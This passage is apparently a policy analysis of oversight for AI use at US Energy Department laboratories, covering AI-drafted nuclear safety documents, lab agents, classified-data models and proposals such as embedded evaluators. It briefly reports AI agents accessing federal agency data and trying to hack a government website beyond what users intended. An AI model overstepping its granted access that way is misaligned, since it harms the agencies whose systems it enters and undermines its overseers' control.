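The executive order does not contain the word "safety", and its protective requirements are about security. The Secretary must run the platform under the rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside collaborators must follow strict, uniform rules on data, and the Secretary must vet people who want access.

The Secretary must therefore both deliver the platform and make sure it is secure. The yearly report covers the platform's status, its spread across the laboratories, its users, research results, partnerships with companies and any new powers the Secretary needs. The order does not require it to cover accidents, security breaches or model test results. The report goes to the President, and the order does not require the Secretary to send it to Congress or publish it.

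The July review comes closest to a safety requirement, because the Secretary had to consider the "technical and operational standards needed" for robotic laboratories. Those standards could cover safety. The order also repeatedly requires the Secretary to follow existing law, so the nuclear safety rules and the worker safety rule still apply, and an order about computing arguably doesn't need to repeat them. But DOE was rewriting many of its other safety requirements in the same year under Project Velocity.

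In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out that an executive order cannot create new legal powers or funding. They thought the order left open who could use the platform and how DOE would vet them. Their main example was biology, where AI and laboratory automation could make it easier to alter dangerous germs. The White House had ordered a replacement for the federal policy on such research in May 2025 but had not finished it by December. Sokhansanj and Arnold saw the mission as a good opportunity to write the missing rules. DOE's anniversary fact sheet mostly reports on projects, money and computers.

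### Four kinds of hazard

"AI safety" at a laboratory can mean several problems, which different offices handle. A robot that mixes the wrong chemicals can hurt someone within minutes. A mistake in an AI-written accident analysis may do no harm until an accident happens years later. A model trained on weapons data could reveal secrets without an accident at the site. An AI agent using a scientist's account could change files or equipment that the scientist never meant it to touch.

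### Plutonium experiments that software helps to choose

Los Alamos has a robot that handles plutonium, but by the laboratory's description it is not an AI system. *A helping hand* (Robinson-Avila, 2024) describes a robotic arm inside a glove box that holds and turns parts for warhead cores while a tool cleans their surfaces. The laboratory started using it in summer 2024 after a safety evaluation. Staff program the arm, watch it and step in if necessary. Workers receive less radiation because they no longer need to keep their hands in the glove box for hours.

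AI has a less direct role in other plutonium work. Hutterer, writing for the laboratory, describes a project called EUCLID, in which researchers used machine learning to design criticality experiments. These experiments bring nuclear material close to, or just up to, a self-sustaining chain reaction to measure how it behaves. The results improve the data behind the laboratory's simulations of reactors and weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory also reports on a tool for identifying nuclear reactions that scientists needed to measure better. The researchers followed its choices, including in experiments on plutonium-239 in Nevada.

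The experiments take place at the National Criticality Experiments Research Center, in the same Device Assembly Facility whose backup batteries worried the Board in 2024. They have more overseers than any other AI work described here. Los Alamos staff run the experiments, and two NNSA field offices supervise them under an agreement. At the Los Alamos field office's request, the Department of Energy (2024) inspected how the centre planned and controlled its work. The Board can ask for documents and give advice, although in 2026 NNSA cut back the information the Board receives about the Nevada site. Of these overseers, only NNSA can forbid an experiment.

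This seems adequate as long as the software only makes suggestions. People still assemble the plutonium, and the same limits apply to how much they can bring together whether the idea came from a program or a colleague. The risk would grow if software began to control the equipment, or if it produced ideas faster than safety staff could review them.

Before giving AI control of equipment in a nuclear building, a contractor would have to check whether the change fitted the approved safety basis. If it did not, DOE would have to approve the change. The rule is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the change, and a software update is easier to overlook than new equipment such as a furnace. The recent glove box fires at Los Alamos showed how easily staff can alter a job without anyone evaluating the new hazards.

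Some laboratories want to use AI more widely in plutonium work. A Los Alamos National Laboratory job advertisement, reposted on a recruitment site, sought someone to lead the use of AI in the division that makes plutonium pits. The Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL) is using machine learning to help package diluted surplus plutonium in drums that prevent a chain reaction. The Board could probably review both, because defense nuclear facilities handle the plutonium.

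### Robots that run chemistry experiments

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Lawrence Berkeley, an Office of Science laboratory, has one called the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and analyse the product. DOE plans to spend $30 million over three years on four test sites for robotics and autonomous science, according to *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (DOE, 2026). The laboratories are supposed to reuse what these sites develop.

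The hazards are the ordinary ones of a chemistry laboratory, such as fire, toxic dust and reactive mixtures. Robots reduce some of them because fewer people have to be in the room, but the equipment can also run all night with nobody watching.

DOE's worker safety rule covers a laboratory like this, so the contractor has to identify the hazards and control them. Although the rule does not mention AI, a contractor whose software can order a dangerous mixture has failed to control a hazard. To catch this, inspectors would have to know which limits the software has, because a list of the chemicals on the shelf is no longer enough when a program can combine them in thousands of ways.

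Outsiders have little say here, except for environmental regulators, who can act on the laboratory's waste and emissions.

### Safety documents that AI drafts

Idaho National Laboratory has tested whether AI can write part of a safety basis. DOE has reason to want this because analysts write these documents mostly by hand while reactor developers wait for them. The NRC spent more than 250,000 staff hours reviewing one commercial reactor design from NuScale.

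Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, used a Microsoft tool to write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety basis, the version for a facility that is still being designed. The chapter covered a real test building at Idaho for small experimental reactors, with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside. The tool splits the reference documents into short passages and retrieves those that match each section's topic. Separate AI agents then research, write and review the text. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old.

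The laboratory's nuclear safety analysts read the chapter and found serious errors:

- It gave the reactor a power of 600 megawatts, in a building designed for no more than 20.
- It described safety systems from other types of reactor, such as emergency core cooling, that this design did not rely on.
- It contained few design figures and did not make clear how important each system was to safety.
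- It included instructions to the AI and parts of the agents' conversations with each other.

The analysts nevertheless estimated that the draft would halve the writing time. Nobody timed the work with and without AI, so the figure is an informed guess. The test also covered only a general description of the plant and its safety case. The detailed accident analysis would be a harder test, and mistakes there would matter more.

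The researchers had good explanations for many of the faults. GPT-4o did worse than newer models in their comparison, but in February 2026 the government cloud they used offered nothing newer than the GPT-4 series, and it was due to retire GPT-4o on 31 March. The people who wrote the tool's instructions were not nuclear safety specialists, the feature that checks the whole document for consistency did not work, and the data for the imaginary reactor had gaps. A current model with better instructions would probably make fewer mistakes.

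Reducing the number of mistakes does not necessarily make the remaining ones easier to catch. An analyst will notice that 600 megawatts is absurd for this building, but could miss a value that is off by a tenth. The researchers saw a similar problem when they changed how closely a passage had to match the topic before the tool could use it. With a loose setting, the chapter included plausible features, such as extra decontamination facilities, that did not clearly come from the project's documents, while the strictest setting left out real details, such as the building's wind and snow loads.

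The plan for the study was more demanding than the study. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, proposed three checks:

1. The project team would verify the facts and see whether the tool gave similar answers each time.
2. Analysts who had not worked on the building's existing, DOE-approved document would score the AI version against it.
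3. DOE staff would carry out a mock review, using the criteria they apply to real submissions.

The February study used a newer document format, so its analysts had no approved version for a direct comparison. The team compared models, tested the tool's settings and collected the analysts' comments, but there was no mock review by DOE. The team still recommended moving on to real work. It chose LOTUS, another reactor test site at Idaho, as the first project and planned to use AI there "to the maximum extent practicable", including for safety basis documents.

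DOE's nuclear energy office also plans to have AI write drafts, which experts will refine and review, a spokesperson said in the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). In a trial for that office, AI from Everstar converted a DOE safety analysis into documents for an NRC licence application. DOE says such tools could make licensing faster and more accurate.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, warns in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that managers could use AI to rush safety reviews without understanding the conditions inside a building. An AI tool might use outdated records or produce text that sounds too certain, leaving workers with incomplete protection. The group is describing a risk, not an incident, but Idaho's analysts did find confidently worded text that was wrong.

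Whether the experts can keep up with the drafts depends on how many experts there are. In February 2026 NNSA's Los Alamos field office approved a new safety basis for the plutonium building, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026). There is no sign that AI wrote any of it. The inspectors reported that by late May the same office had only about 75 per cent of its planned staff and expected to lose several more people, many of whom oversee the contractor's safety (DNFSB). If AI doubled the number of documents a contractor could submit, an office like this would have to review them faster or less thoroughly. Idaho's longer-term plan is to give DOE's reviewers an AI tool too, which would check the design data for consistency. That could catch errors people miss, unless both sides use similar models that make similar mistakes.

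Formally, a DOE official must approve the safety basis and can refuse to do so. The Board can review it for a defense nuclear facility, but probably not for LOTUS, which DOE is building to test new reactors. If a company later wants to sell one of those reactors commercially, the NRC can also reject the company's documents, whether people or AI wrote them.

### Models trained on laboratory data

Training a large model on Lux creates few physical hazards beyond those of any machine room, and the worker safety rule covers electricity and cooling. The more important issues are what the model learns and who can use it. The executive order calls for models trained on open and restricted government data, and for the supercomputers to generate new data.

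DOE controls most of this. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it decides which weapons information is classified, and the laboratories cannot put classified material into an unclassified model. Data that is harmless on its own is harder to handle, because a model might combine many unclassified results into something useful to a weapons designer. Someone at DOE would have to recognise this before releasing the model.

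The laboratories already use AI with sensitive material. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes a Los Alamos tool for searching classified documents in an archive that holds millions of weapons papers dating back to the Manhattan Project. More than 10,000 people, nearly everyone at Sandia with their own computer, have used the laboratory's chat system, according to Sandia Lab News. Staff can enter certain kinds of sensitive information. The system's developers say it does not learn from users' questions, which should reduce the risk that it reveals one person's sensitive information to another.

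An AI tool that searches documents can check what each user is allowed to read before it shows anything. But there is no reliable way to remove a document's contents from a model that has trained on it, so the whole model has to be kept as secret as the most sensitive material it learned from.

DOE can restrict, withhold or shut down a model, but the auditors can only recommend a different decision. The federal programme on dangerous germs has no authority over a model that might help someone design such a germ.

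### Agents on laboratory networks

AI agents raise a different security problem, because an agent may do something its user did not intend. In September 2026 the government technology news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. Those were not laboratory systems, but the Genesis Mission is supposed to give agents access to supercomputers, datasets and eventually robots, so a similar mistake at a laboratory could have physical effects.

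The executive order's vetting rules are poorly suited to AI agents. They apply to the "users and collaborators" who seek access, but an agent working for an approved scientist uses access that DOE has already granted. The laboratory would need to limit what the agent can reach, record what it does and require a person's approval for risky steps. Ordinary cybersecurity rules call for some of this, but they assume that authorised users are usually people who know what they are trying to do.

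DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments can test the laboratories' network security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, can order civilian agencies to fix security flaws. Its orders do not apply to national security systems, which include much of the weapons laboratories' most sensitive computing.

| Case | Who can stop it | Who can only inspect or advise |
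|---|---|---|
| Plutonium experiments in Nevada that software helps to choose | The contractor and NNSA | The Board; Enterprise Assessments |
| Robotic chemistry at a science laboratory | The contractor and DOE; environmental regulators, over waste and emissions | Enterprise Assessments; Inspector General; GAO |
| Safety basis drafted with AI | The DOE official who approves it; the NRC, if the reactor needs a commercial licence | The Board, for defense nuclear facilities only; Enterprise Assessments |
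| Model trained on Lux | DOE | Inspector General; GAO |
| Agent on a laboratory network | The contractor and DOE; Homeland Security can order some fixes on civilian systems | Enterprise Assessments; Inspector General |

### The rules on AI itself

The White House budget office sets general rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its main memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a plan for complying and list its uses of AI every year. Agencies must also test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep people in charge. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

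An AI system that DOE reviewers relied on to approve a safety basis would seem to meet that definition. A drafting tool probably would not, because an expert is supposed to correct the draft before anyone relies on it. The agency itself decides whether a system meets the definition, does the testing and can waive the requirements. The memorandum also excludes national security systems. So for DOE it mostly adds more internal checks, and it adds none for some of the weapons work.

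In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards, signed an agreement with DOE's Office of Science to work together on AI for the Genesis Mission. Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* that they will concentrate on fields where both have expertise, including quantum science, biotechnology and new materials. NIST plans to do part of its work through research centres that it runs with MITRE, a non-profit company. NIST could still develop useful tests for laboratory AI, but it would be a partner in the programme rather than an outside checker, and it is not a regulator.

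Idaho's researchers reported in February that they had found no objective standard for judging AI-written nuclear safety documents. They recommended creating one that measures how often the AI invents facts and whether its references lead to the right sources. They also suggested learning from other agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which has published a plan for assuring the safety of AI in aviation.

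The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies covers the laboratories only indirectly. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The commitments are voluntary, and none of the six companies runs a national laboratory. The laboratories use the companies' products, as Idaho did with GPT-4o, so they could benefit if an auditor finds a fault in a model. But a company's auditor would have no obvious reason to check what data or equipment a laboratory had connected to the model. The accord also does not cover models that the laboratories train themselves.

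### The Board and AI

The Board appears to have published no statement on AI at defense nuclear facilities. Its public documents on AI concern its own office work. DNFSB's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an internal directive approved in January, governs how its staff may use AI tools. DNFSB's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) is its response to the Office of Management and Budget. In November 2025 the Board had no AI uses to report and was still trying to buy suitable software, according to DNFSB's *AI Use Case Annual Inventory*.

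This is understandable, since the Board had other problems in 2026 and AI in defense nuclear facilities still seems mostly to give advice. The Board also does not need an AI policy to act. If a contractor relied on AI for a control in a nuclear building, the Board's engineers could review it as they would any other control.

The Board has come closest to overseeing AI safety through its reviews of DOE's quality assurance order, which sets out how contractors check their work. In December 2024 DOE removed the order's requirements for safety software, the programs a nuclear facility depends on to calculate hazards or run safety equipment (DNFSB, *Annual Directives Letter*, 2026). DOE also stopped requiring contractors to follow the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality standard for nuclear facilities. The deleted requirements would have been a natural starting point for checking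 an AI tool that calculated hazards or ran safety equipment. They still apply to contractors whose contracts list the older version of the order, until DOE updates those contracts.

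## What would independent oversight of laboratory AI need, and is it likely?

An independent overseer of laboratory AI would need a legal right to information, and clear rules for what happens when the Department of Energy (DOE) refuses or ignores a request, or when the overseer has vacant seats. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has the legal right, but its law handles these situations poorly. Congress is unlikely to create an AI overseer in the next few years. A Senate bill from 2025 would instead have DOE test AI developed by others. Two AI companies have gone further than DOE by letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

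The lessons for AI that follow are inferences from the Board's record. Neither the Board nor DOE seems to have proposed them.

### What to copy from the Board's law, and what to change

Independent oversight would need someone to decide what the overseer covers. Nobody is responsible for settling disputes about the Board's jurisdiction, so in 2026 NNSA could call a schedule of plutonium experiments outside the Board's mission. Defining the overseer's scope by facility would also work poorly for AI, because a model can run on a computer in Tennessee and choose an experiment in Nevada. A list of covered uses would work better, such as controlling hazardous equipment or helping to write safety documents. The overseer could then decide whether a system's use is on the list, with appeals going to someone outside DOE.

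In 2019, Congress closed a loophole by separating the Board's access from DOE's hazard categories. The White House's AI rules still have a similar loophole, because each agency decides which of its own systems are "high-impact".

The Board has a very strongly worded right to information, and a federal court can enforce its subpoenas. But the Board and DOE both belong to the executive branch, and a court might be reluctant to settle a dispute between them. Another gap matters more for AI. Under the statute as DNFSB publishes it, contractors must cooperate only "to the extent provided in such contract" or with their consent, and the duty applies only to contractors that operate a defense nuclear facility. DOE writes those contracts. A company that only supplies a laboratory with an AI model has no duty to cooperate with the Board under this clause. A law on laboratory AI would have to cover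 suppliers too, or require laboratories to buy models on terms that let an overseer test them.

The half-yearly reports to Congress on denials leave out requests that nobody answers. If silence counted as a refusal after a deadline, such as the 15 working days that DOE's 2001 manual set as a target, the Secretary would have to explain the silence to Congress.

In 2019 Congress reached a sensible compromise on drafts by letting the Board see internal advice but barring it from publishing any. An AI overseer would have even more reason to examine work early. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing a model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally and many depend on the procedures and controls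 around it. A laboratory could likewise use a model for months before anyone called it finished.

The easiest way for a President to weaken a board is to leave its vacancies unfilled. Congress could drop the one-year limit on acting without a quorum, so the remaining members could act for as long as seats stay empty. It could also authorize senior staff by law to set reporting requirements, which would end the dispute over whether the Board's last delegation is still valid. Letting members serve until they are replaced would help too, though Congress mostly ended that practice in 2019 to remove members who would not cooperate. The law already requires the President to arrange for the National Academy of Sciences to keep a list of qualified candidates, so a shortage of names would be a weak reason for leaving seats empty.

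Congress could help enforce the Secretary's duty to answer by withholding part of an office's budget until the answer arrives. For AI, the slowness of the process is a bigger problem. If both sides use the standard time limits in full, a recommendation takes about five and a half months to go from first draft to implementation plan, and DOE then has a year to carry out the plan. By then a laboratory may have changed models twice. Letters with short deadlines and inspectors on site would suit AI better than formal recommendations.

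The Board publishes its own findings, except for classified and legally protected material. That independence is worth copying, but the statute doesn't require the Board to publish its routine reports, and it suspended many of them in 2026. An AI overseer should have to publish regularly and say when material it had to leave out would have affected a reader's view of its conclusions. Some evaluators at AI companies already have the right to do that.

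### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. By October Anthropic had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions.

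The earlier terms were worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used much more of the company's private data. The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. So an evaluator that depended on Anthropic for access still publicly disagreed with it on an important point.

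OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can test a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and read the models' step-by-step reasoning, selected internal tests and the documents that set out OpenAI's case for safety.

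OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. In exchange, Transluce can report every request it made and whether OpenAI agreed, and can say whether redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

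Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. But the evaluators can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The Board's 2011 Hanford investigation relied heavily on testimony, so this rule would have badly weakened it.

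Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed but was glad the pilot was happening at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. The objection about ties is fair, and METR discloses them, but METR's November review suggests that they do not prevent disagreement. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

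DOE could copy these agreements without a new law, for example by inviting university researchers to examine the software at Lawrence Berkeley's robotic laboratory. The department is used to outside inspectors, since the Board's resident inspectors already work at five of its sites. But DOE would control what the evaluators saw and whether they got security clearances, and it could send them home. It also might not keep to such an agreement. In July 2026, the Board reported that many of DOE's restrictions were inconsistent with the 2022 agreement that Congress had told the two agencies to write.

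### A wider Board or a new one

Congress could extend the Board's authority to laboratory AI by changing the definition of the facilities it oversees. It would also need to change the membership rules, because all five members must be experts in nuclear safety. The law limits the staff to the equivalent of 130 full-time employees, and the Board already has about 110. The Board has more than 35 years of experience with DOE, offices at the sites and engineers with clearances. But it would still face the access dispute, and some seventy technical staff would have to divide their time between plutonium buildings and chemistry robots, so the Board might reasonably give priority to the plutonium.

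A smaller step would need no new law. The Board already has the authority to carry out special studies of safety at defense nuclear facilities and to bring in outside experts, including the research arm of the National Academies. A restored Board could use these powers to examine how Los Alamos and Savannah River use AI around plutonium. That would leave out the science laboratories but cover the places where a mistake could do the most harm.

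A new board could start with better rules and the right experts, though finding those experts would take some care. The law governing the existing Board bars members with a significant financial relationship with DOE or any of its contractors, and many AI specialists work for companies that are partners in the Genesis Mission. Anthropic has a similar rule that its evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out when METR moved in that access is not enough. Evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

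The greater obstacle is the time it takes to set up a board and confirm its members. The Board took about a year to open, and its last two members each waited about two years for confirmation. If Congress created an AI board in 2027, it might have no members until 2029.

DOE has advisers who know about AI. In July 2026 it appointed 20 people from research, energy finance, AI and cybersecurity to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, according to *DOE Names New Members to Secretary of Energy Advisory Board* (Edwards 2026). They may give good advice, but they cannot provide independent oversight because the department chose them.

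### Regulators and government testers

Outside regulation would be the strongest option because a regulator can forbid things. It would mean extending existing regulators' authority to the laboratories. OSHA could inspect a robotic chemistry laboratory as it would a private one, and the NRC could license research reactors and check any AI that their safety depended on. But neither agency has rules that fit an AI agent with access to a laboratory's computers, or a model that has learned sensitive facts.

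The NRC is also relying more on DOE's work. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from DOE and the Defense Department when they apply for a reactor licence, which avoids repeating tests (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). Under this rule, an error in an AI-written DOE document could also end up in a commercial application, though the NRC could still catch it.

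The government's main AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, so it is outside DOE, though NIST is DOE's partner in the Genesis Mission. CAISI has tested companies' models under voluntary agreements, and DOE could ask it to test a laboratory's model before release, for example to see how much the model would help a weapons designer. This would be an outside check on one hazard, but it would reveal little about whether a robot's software limits what it can mix. Government testing has also had problems. *Transformer*, an AI policy newsletter, criticised it in April 2026 under the headline *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

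| Question | The Board's law, widened or copied | Outside regulator | CAISI testing | Evaluators inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles what it covers? | Nobody; the law only has a definition | The regulator, then the courts | Whoever agrees to a test | The company, by contract |
| Is access a right? | Yes, but hard to enforce | Yes, with penalties | No | Only under the contract |
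| Does anyone report refusals? | Yes, if the request was in writing and DOE denied it | The regulator can punish them | No duty to | Transluce will publish OpenAI's |
| Can it see unfinished work? | Yes in law, often not in 2026 | Sometimes, before a formal application | If the developer allows it | Yes, within an agreed scope |
| What if seats are empty? | Recommendations stop after a year | Staff can continue most work | It has a director, not a board | Does not apply |
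| Must anyone answer it? | Yes, but silence has no penalty | Yes | No | No, though Transluce can appeal to a board committee |
| Who publishes? | The overseer, except protected material | The regulator | The government | The evaluator, after any redactions |

No option does well on every question. A law modelled on the one that governs the Board, with a deadline for answers and a better rule for vacancies, would probably suit the weapons laboratories best, because few regulators could work with so much secret material. Regulators that already inspect private laboratories would make more sense for the science laboratories, where most of the work is open.

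### The case against a new overseer

DOE does not seem to have argued publicly against an independent overseer for AI, probably because no one has formally proposed one. But officials and laboratory directors have argued against independent oversight of nuclear safety, and some of their arguments also apply to AI.

Most laboratory AI is not dangerous. A program that predicts the strength of an alloy can be wrong without hurting anyone. In January 2026 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore said they wanted to rely more on commercial standards where hazards were low. By that reasoning, most AI projects would need no special overseer. This is a good reason to limit an overseer to a few dangerous uses, but a weak one for having no overseer at all.

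Limiting the scope of oversight would require a way to rank AI hazards, and AI has no agreed equivalent of the hazard categories for nuclear buildings. Idaho National Laboratory's researchers could not find an objective standard even for one narrow use, AI-written safety documents. The 2025 Senate bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which reflects the size of the training run but not what the model controls. A small program that decides what a robot heats in a furnace would fall far below that threshold.

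AI that controls equipment could take its ranking from that equipment. Software that moves plutonium would then get the same scrutiny as the building it works in. This would not help with an agent that can reach many systems, and nobody has a convincing ranking for such agents yet.

The most familiar objection to independent oversight is that it causes delay. Defence officials raised it in 1988, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty used it to reject the tritium recommendation, and DOE justified its 2026 cuts to safety orders by saying that the requirements took up scientists' time. The Board's record gives this objection little support. But an overseer of laboratory AI would send its questions to the same specialists who have to check the AI's work, and the Los Alamos field office is already short of staff. An overseer that sent many letters about minor projects could therefore make the laboratories less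 safe.

James McConnell and Greg Sosson based part of their case on secrecy in their March 2026 memorandum on the Board's access. Anthropic has a similar concern that some of its own information could help malicious actors or competitors. It responded by letting evaluators see more than the public can and publish their conclusions. Congress chose much the same solution for the Board in 2019. The Board's staff have also handled weapons information for more than three decades, so secrecy alone does not rule out an outside overseer. But it would shrink the pool of evaluators, because few people have both a weapons clearance and experience testing advanced AI.

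The most persuasive objection to independent oversight is that existing rules, especially DOE's worker safety rule, already cover the physical work. Sean Sullivan made a similar point about duplication when he proposed abolishing the Board in 2017. Idaho's AI work offers some evidence for this objection, since the laboratory's own analysts caught the errors in the AI-written chapter.

But that was a trial with an imaginary reactor, and no company was waiting for the document. DOE also enforces these rules itself, and in 2024 it removed requirements for safety software that would have applied to some AI tools. Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur have asked whether the department's newer changes weaken its oversight of contractors. Tri-Valley CAREs fears that managers will use AI to rush safety reviews. These concerns support having someone outside the department check whether it applies its existing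 rules, though they do not show that laboratories need new safety rules for every use of AI.

### Making DOE the tester

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September to have DOE evaluate other organisations' AI. Hawley's office argued in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that AI's risks were growing unchecked and that developers should have to give DOE information before releasing a new system.

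The bill would work like this:

1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, DOE sets up a programme to test advanced AI, including in classified settings.
2. Developers must take part and hand over whatever DOE asks for, which may include code, training data and the model itself.
3. A developer that refuses, or releases a model without complying, pays at least $1 million a day.
4. DOE gives each developer a report on the risks it found. Within 360 days of the law taking effect, it also sends Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which it updates every year.
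5. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

The Senate bill on advanced AI would require developers to take part in its framework and supply information, but it sets no pass mark and gives DOE no power to reject a model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill's requirements, reporting that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) still called the bill regulation in practice, because of the fines, and expected it to grow into active regulation. The review also noted that the bill provides no new money.

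DOE has supercomputers, secure buildings and people who know how nuclear weapons work, so it can run tests that a nonprofit could not. The bill also directs the department to arrange independent outside assessments "to the extent feasible".

The bill does not say who would check DOE. It covers developers that make AI for interstate or foreign commerce, which probably leaves out a model that a laboratory trains for its own research. A contractor that released a laboratory model to the public might be covered, but DOE would then be judging work it had paid for. The department is also promoting AI through the Genesis Mission, with computing and tools from some AI companies, which gives it a conflict of interest similar to the old Atomic Energy Commission's.

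The bill would also give DOE much stronger powers over AI companies than the Board has ever had over DOE. A company that withheld information would face a large daily fine, whereas DOE has faced no penalty for leaving the Board's requests unanswered for months. Testing companies' models would not make DOE's own AI safer unless Congress gave an outside body comparable power over DOE.

Staffing is also in doubt. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that, according to GAO, NNSA had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security after losing more staff than it had recently gained. Without new money, a new testing programme would probably compete for some of the same people.

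### What Congress is likely to do

The Senate sent the Hawley and Blumenthal bill to its commerce committee on the day they introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after that. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. It also runs against the administration's general approach. When the bill appeared, FedScoop reported that President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on AI safety.

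Congress has recently paid more attention to nuclear energy at DOE than to the department's AI. In November 2026 House leaders scheduled votes on six nuclear bills under a fast procedure meant for measures with broad support, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Finds Its Fast Lane for Nuclear Legislation* (2026). The bills' subjects included transparency at DOE, reactor licensing, uranium enrichment and pay for senior regulators, but not AI.

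Democrats take control of both houses in January. *GOP mainstay Fleischmann suggests nuclear advocates befriend new Democrats in Congress* (Rorie, 2026) reports that Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican, has urged the nuclear industry to build ties with the new members. Support for nuclear projects may therefore survive the change. Murray and Kaptur's record is a better guide to the prospects for oversight, since they had already challenged DOE's rewriting of its safety orders while in the minority. Murray is now in line to lead the Senate subcommittee that funds the department, which would let her call officials to hearings and propose conditions on DOE's money. Congress used its spending bills this way in 2018 and 2019, when it pressed the department to consult on Order 140.1.

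If Congress changed the Board's statute, it would probably do so through a defence act. Of the 16 laws that DNFSB's booklet lists as creating or amending the statute up to 2023, 15 were defence acts. Defence acts usually pass every year, so a short clause on access or vacancies has a reasonable chance of becoming law. The President would have to sign it, though, and could still leave the seats empty.

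A new AI board is much less likely. In 1988 Congress acted after Chernobyl and years of scandals at the weapons plants, and still created only an advisory body. Laboratory AI has had no comparable accident. Congress could more easily order a study, as it did in 1988 for DOE's non-defence nuclear facilities, and ask the National Academies to examine the question for AI.
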